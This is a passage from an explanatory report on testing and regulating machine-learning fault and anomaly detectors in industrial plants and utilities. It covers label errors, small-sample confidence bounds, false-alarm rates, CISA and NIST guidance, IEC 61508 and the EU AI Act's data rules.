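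Critics think the guidance could delay the work. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports their concern that the guidance offers utilities work-arounds and emphasises obstacles instead of solutions. The American Water Works Association, a trade body, has also challenged the underlying rule. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) states that a federal court was due to hear the case on 30 September 2026, with the Trump administration defending the rule.

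### When the method works for control-system data

Active learning can help a plant when someone can get the correct label for a chosen example at a known price. For example, an engineer can calibrate a suspect pressure transmitter, open a gearbox to look for wear, or examine a stretch of grid measurements. The model should select the examples whose labels would most improve its later decisions.

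Crews in Flint could check a service line at any time because its material stays the same from year to year. Most plants lack this advantage. A valve that stuck for an hour in March may look normal in June, so a plant that wants to buy labels for short-lived faults must send someone quickly or save enough evidence for a later investigation.

Hazardous lines were also common, affecting about 36% of properties, so random hydrovac inspections at $250 each would cost about $700 for every hazardous line found. In the earlier rare-fault example, an engineer would have to check about 1,000 random windows to find each fault. A model can shorten that search by picking suspicious windows, though some checks should still be random, as with electricity inspections.

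Paying for more inspections cannot produce labels for events that have not happened. If a plant has never had a cracked pump housing or an attack on its controllers, its archive contains no example for the model to select. The operator then has to rely on staged, simulated or borrowed examples, with the drawbacks described earlier.

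## Testing and approving a model when labels are few or wrong

Developers have to hold back some of an operator's labels to test the model. These test labels usually come from the same logs, inspections or experiments as the training labels and contain the same kinds of error. Besides making the model worse during training, such errors make it look better or worse than it is during testing. If enough test labels are wrong, an operator can choose the weaker of two models.

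### Scoring a detector against an incomplete log

Suppose 1,000 real events happen during a test, and the operators' log lists 600 of them. Detector A finds 900 of the real events, 540 of which are in the log, and raises no false alarms. Its true precision is 100%, but its precision measured against the log is 540/900, or 60%, because nobody logged the other 360 events. Some of the unlisted grid anomalies were probably also real events that nobody had logged.

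Detector B learned from an earlier part of the same log and flags only the kinds of event that operators tend to record. It finds 560 events, all of them in the log.

| | Measured precision | True precision | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Detector B | 100% | 100% | 93% | 56% |

B scores higher on both measures, although A finds 340 more events. The log cannot expose B's gaps because it has the same ones.

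A's measured recall is correct only because A finds 90% of both the logged and the unlogged events. Operators and most detectors find strong events more easily than weak ones, so recall measured against a log is usually too high.

### Expert review of disagreements

Engineers can improve the test by examining every mismatch between the detector's alarms and the log. For detector A, these are the 360 alarms with no log entry and the 60 log entries with no alarm. If they judge every case correctly, they add 360 events to the log, and A's measured precision rises to its true value of 100%.

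However, measured recall becomes less accurate. The log now lists 960 events, of which A found 900, so recall appears to be 94% when it is really 90%. The engineers reviewed only disagreements between the log and the detector, so they never looked for the 40 events that both had missed.

This kind of review also misses errors that appear in both the log and the model's output. If operators had logged 30 maintenance tests as faults and a model had learned to flag such tests, all 30 would still count as correct detections. Scores against the corrected log are also biased towards the detector whose alarms the engineers checked. A new detector that found the 40 events missing from the log would appear to raise 40 false alarms until somebody reviewed those too.

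Engineers can also reduce the bias by checking a random sample of the cases where the log and the detector agree. This is easy for the 540 matching events but hard for quiet periods, where most random checks would find nothing, as in the earlier rare-fault example.

The overlap between the two sources offers a cheaper estimate, which ecologists use to count animals they cannot all catch:

total events = logged events × detected events / events in both = 600 × 900 / 540 = 1,000

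This works only if the log and the detector miss events independently. Suppose the detector found 590 of the 600 logged events but only 160 of the 400 unlogged ones, because both sources tend to miss weak events. The estimate would be 600 × 750 / 590, or about 763 events, which is 237 fewer than the true total of 1,000.

### What a perfect score on a few events proves

Even with correct labels, a test with few events gives only a loose lower bound on a model's detection rate. If a test contains 14 independent events and a detector finds each with probability d, it finds all 14 with probability d¹⁴, which is still about 5% when d is 81%. A score of 14 out of 14 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the detection rate is above about 81%.

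| Events in the test, all detected | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 37% |
| 7 | above 65% |
| 14 | above 81% |
| 29 | above 90% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

The Porto metro record has three events, the industrial pump record has seven, and the test half of the SWaT recording has 14. Missing just one of 14 events lowers the detection rate that the test can support from 81% to 70%.

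The supported rate is also lower if the events are alike. Suppose ten of the 14 were the same valve leaking on different days. A detector that detected the leak once would probably detect it every time, so the test would be closer to one with five independent events. Finding all five would support only a rate above 55%.

These figures assume that developers use the test once. If they try ten unrelated models, each with a true detection rate of 81%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will score 14 out of 14. Reporting only that model's result would be misleading.

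### Splitting by event, time and site

Developers also have to decide which data to hold back for testing. Suppose they randomly assign 80% of the rows from the earlier ten-hour fault to training and 20% to testing. About 96% of the test rows will have a training row one second before or after them, so the model can score well by recognising a fault it was trained on.

Splitting by event keeps each fault, and the readings just before and after it, in the same set. This tests whether the model can recognise another fault on the same equipment. Splitting by time trains the model on earlier data and tests it on later data, which also shows whether it still works after sensors, staff and seasons have changed. Splitting by site keeps a whole plant or machine out of training. An operator who wants a model for one plant needs the time split most, while a company that sells models to many plants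 also needs the site split.

All of these splits use up scarce events. If the developers of a model for the industrial pump held back two of its seven faults, finding both would only support a claim that the detection rate is above 22%. They could instead train seven models, leaving out a different fault each time and testing on it. Finding all seven faults would support a rate above 65%, but the result would describe seven slightly different models, most of them trained on faults that happened after the one they were tested on. They could also train on the first three faults and test on the fourth, then add the fourth to the training data and test on the fifth, and so on up to the seventh. This keeps the faults in order but gives only four tests, so finding all four faults would support a rate above 47%.

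Developers must also set alarm thresholds and choose signals without using the test data. Cleaning the test labels can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model disagrees with 50 of 1,000 test labels, and a cleaning program deletes 40 of those examples because their labels look suspicious. The measured error rate falls from 5% to about 1%, even if the labels were right and the model was wrong. Corrections to test labels should be based on evidence independent of the model, such as a repair report.

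### From an error rate to alarms per day

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how often the model makes a decision:

false alarms per day = normal readings judged per day × false-alarm rate

A model that checks one reading a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If 0.1% of those were false alarms, it would raise about 86 a day. At one reading a minute, it would raise about 1.4. A plant that ran 500 models at this slower rate, one for each machine, would get about 720 false alarms a day.

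CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with how often real events happen. The model that classifies one reading a minute would raise about 526 false alarms a year. If the machine it monitors had ten faults a year and the model caught them all, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The agencies warn that false alarms can distract operators, cause unnecessary downtime and lead to further human error.

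To limit that model to one false alarm a week, developers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% and enough normal data to confirm it. Three weeks of testing without a false alarm would show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than about one a week, provided those weeks resemble the rest of the year.

Developers often reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged readings in a row. If errors were independent, three in a row, each with a 0.1% chance, would happen once in a billion attempts. But a drifting sensor that is wrong at 10:00 will still be wrong at 10:01, so the real rate is much higher. Running the complete alarm rule on a long recording of normal operation and counting the alarms is safer than assuming independence.

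### Safeguards for a model in use

Since a test with few or doubtful labels leaves so much uncertain, operators need safeguards that still work when the test result is wrong.

In a trial without control authority, the model receives live readings and staff record its answers, but the model cannot send commands. The trial shows how the model handles data from the working plant, which may differ from the test recording. CISA and its partners recommend testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. They also prefer the plant to send data out to the model, so that the model has no permanent connection into the OT network.

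Such a trial reveals false alarms much sooner than missed faults. A plant with ten faults a year can expect two or three in a three-month trial, with an 8% chance of none. Staff need to investigate the alarms and some randomly chosen quiet periods, or the trial will produce no new labels. Once crews start acting on the alarms, the labels become harder to interpret, because early repairs hide when the parts would have failed.

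A model can handle operating conditions and kinds of event missing from its training data by abstaining, which means giving no answer when the readings are too unlike those it learned from. For example, it might abstain when a tank fills above any level in the stored data. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for guidance from NIST, gives the example of plant monitoring that checks for changes "outside verified regions of validity". Abstaining does not help if the training data already contain the fault. It can also make a test score misleading. Suppose a model abstains during 2% of hours, mostly in storms, and half of all faults happen during those hours. If it detects 90% of the other faults, its overall detection rate is only 45%.

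Independent protective systems, such as relays and relief valves, protect against dangerous faults that nobody has labelled. They act when a physical quantity crosses a limit, regardless of what the model has learned. They need sensors separate from the model's, and they tend to act late, so they may prevent an explosion but not months of wear. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, and to plan how to bypass an AI system that fails.

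People can make up for labels that lack context. An operator who knows that a crew is testing a pump can dismiss an alarm that the model raises because an earlier maintenance test was mislabelled. But an operator who sees only the same readings as the model may make the same mistake. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI results against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. Staff also have limited time to check alarms. At five minutes each, the 720 daily false alarms in the earlier example would take 60 hours a day.

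Drift monitoring checks whether training data have gone out of date. A program can do this without labels by comparing new readings with old ones, but the comparison does not show whether the model's answers are still right. To find that out, staff need new labels from regular checks, much like the manual calibrations that the US nuclear regulator still requires. CISA and its partners also recommend updating models with new data. Each update produces a different model, so a score of 14 out of 14 for the old version may not apply to the new one.

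### Official advice and functional-safety standards

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, nine agencies in seven countries, is voluntary. It calls for high-quality data but sets no minimum for label accuracy or for the number of events in a test. Its worked example is a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and false alarms must be "rare". If failures are infrequent, a plant could meet the downtime target by luck, for example by having three similar failures in a year instead of four.

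NIST is planning more specific guidance for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley's note of April 2026 says the guidance will cover testing, fail-safe operation and systems that "degrade gracefully" when conditions worsen, but the note sets no requirements. The page for NIST's *Concept Note*, last updated the same month, has no later draft. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its general *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) for comment. The announcement lists no changes about AI.

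Functional safety is the branch of engineering for systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as automatic shutdowns. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, sets levels according to how often a safety function may fail. For a function that is rarely needed, the lowest level allows fewer than one failure in ten demands, and the next allows fewer than one in 100. To support those limits by testing alone, a detector would have to find 29 independent events without a miss for the lowest level and 299 for the next. Few of the datasets described earlier have enough independent events for even the lowest level.

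Standards bodies are still working out how to apply such requirements to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses the use of AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. CISA and its partners say that current AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

### The EU's binding rule on data quality

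Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legally binding requirements for the data behind "high-risk" AI systems. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A recital, or explanatory passage, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* makes clear that the data include the labels. Developers must manage how they label and clean the data, identify gaps that would prevent compliance and plan how to address them. The data must also reflect the particular setting where the system will be used, which is a good reason to test on data from the plant itself.

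Article 10 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

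The rule will also cover only some of the models that utilities use. In critical infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk if it is a "safety component", meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| A pressure sensor that uses AI to monitor drinking-water supply | Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline with separate safety systems |
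| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Warning grid operators of a possible outage, as one precaution among several |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Monitoring a grid's communication networks for cyberattacks |

By these examples, a model that predicts gearbox failures would probably not be high-risk. A model that detects grid anomalies is harder to classify, because in another example on the page, detection is not high-risk when a human operator checks the anomalies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

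If the examples stand, keeping a human in charge could exempt some models from Article 10 and its duty to check their labels. In the outage example, the Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage and that the system is only one of several precautions. That reasoning is fair if operators would notice the problem without the model, but CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

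Article 10, the agencies' guidance and the NIST note set no limit on the rate of label errors. A single limit for all labels would be of little use when faults are rare. The rare-fault record described earlier would pass a 1% limit, even though about three quarters of its fault labels were wrong.
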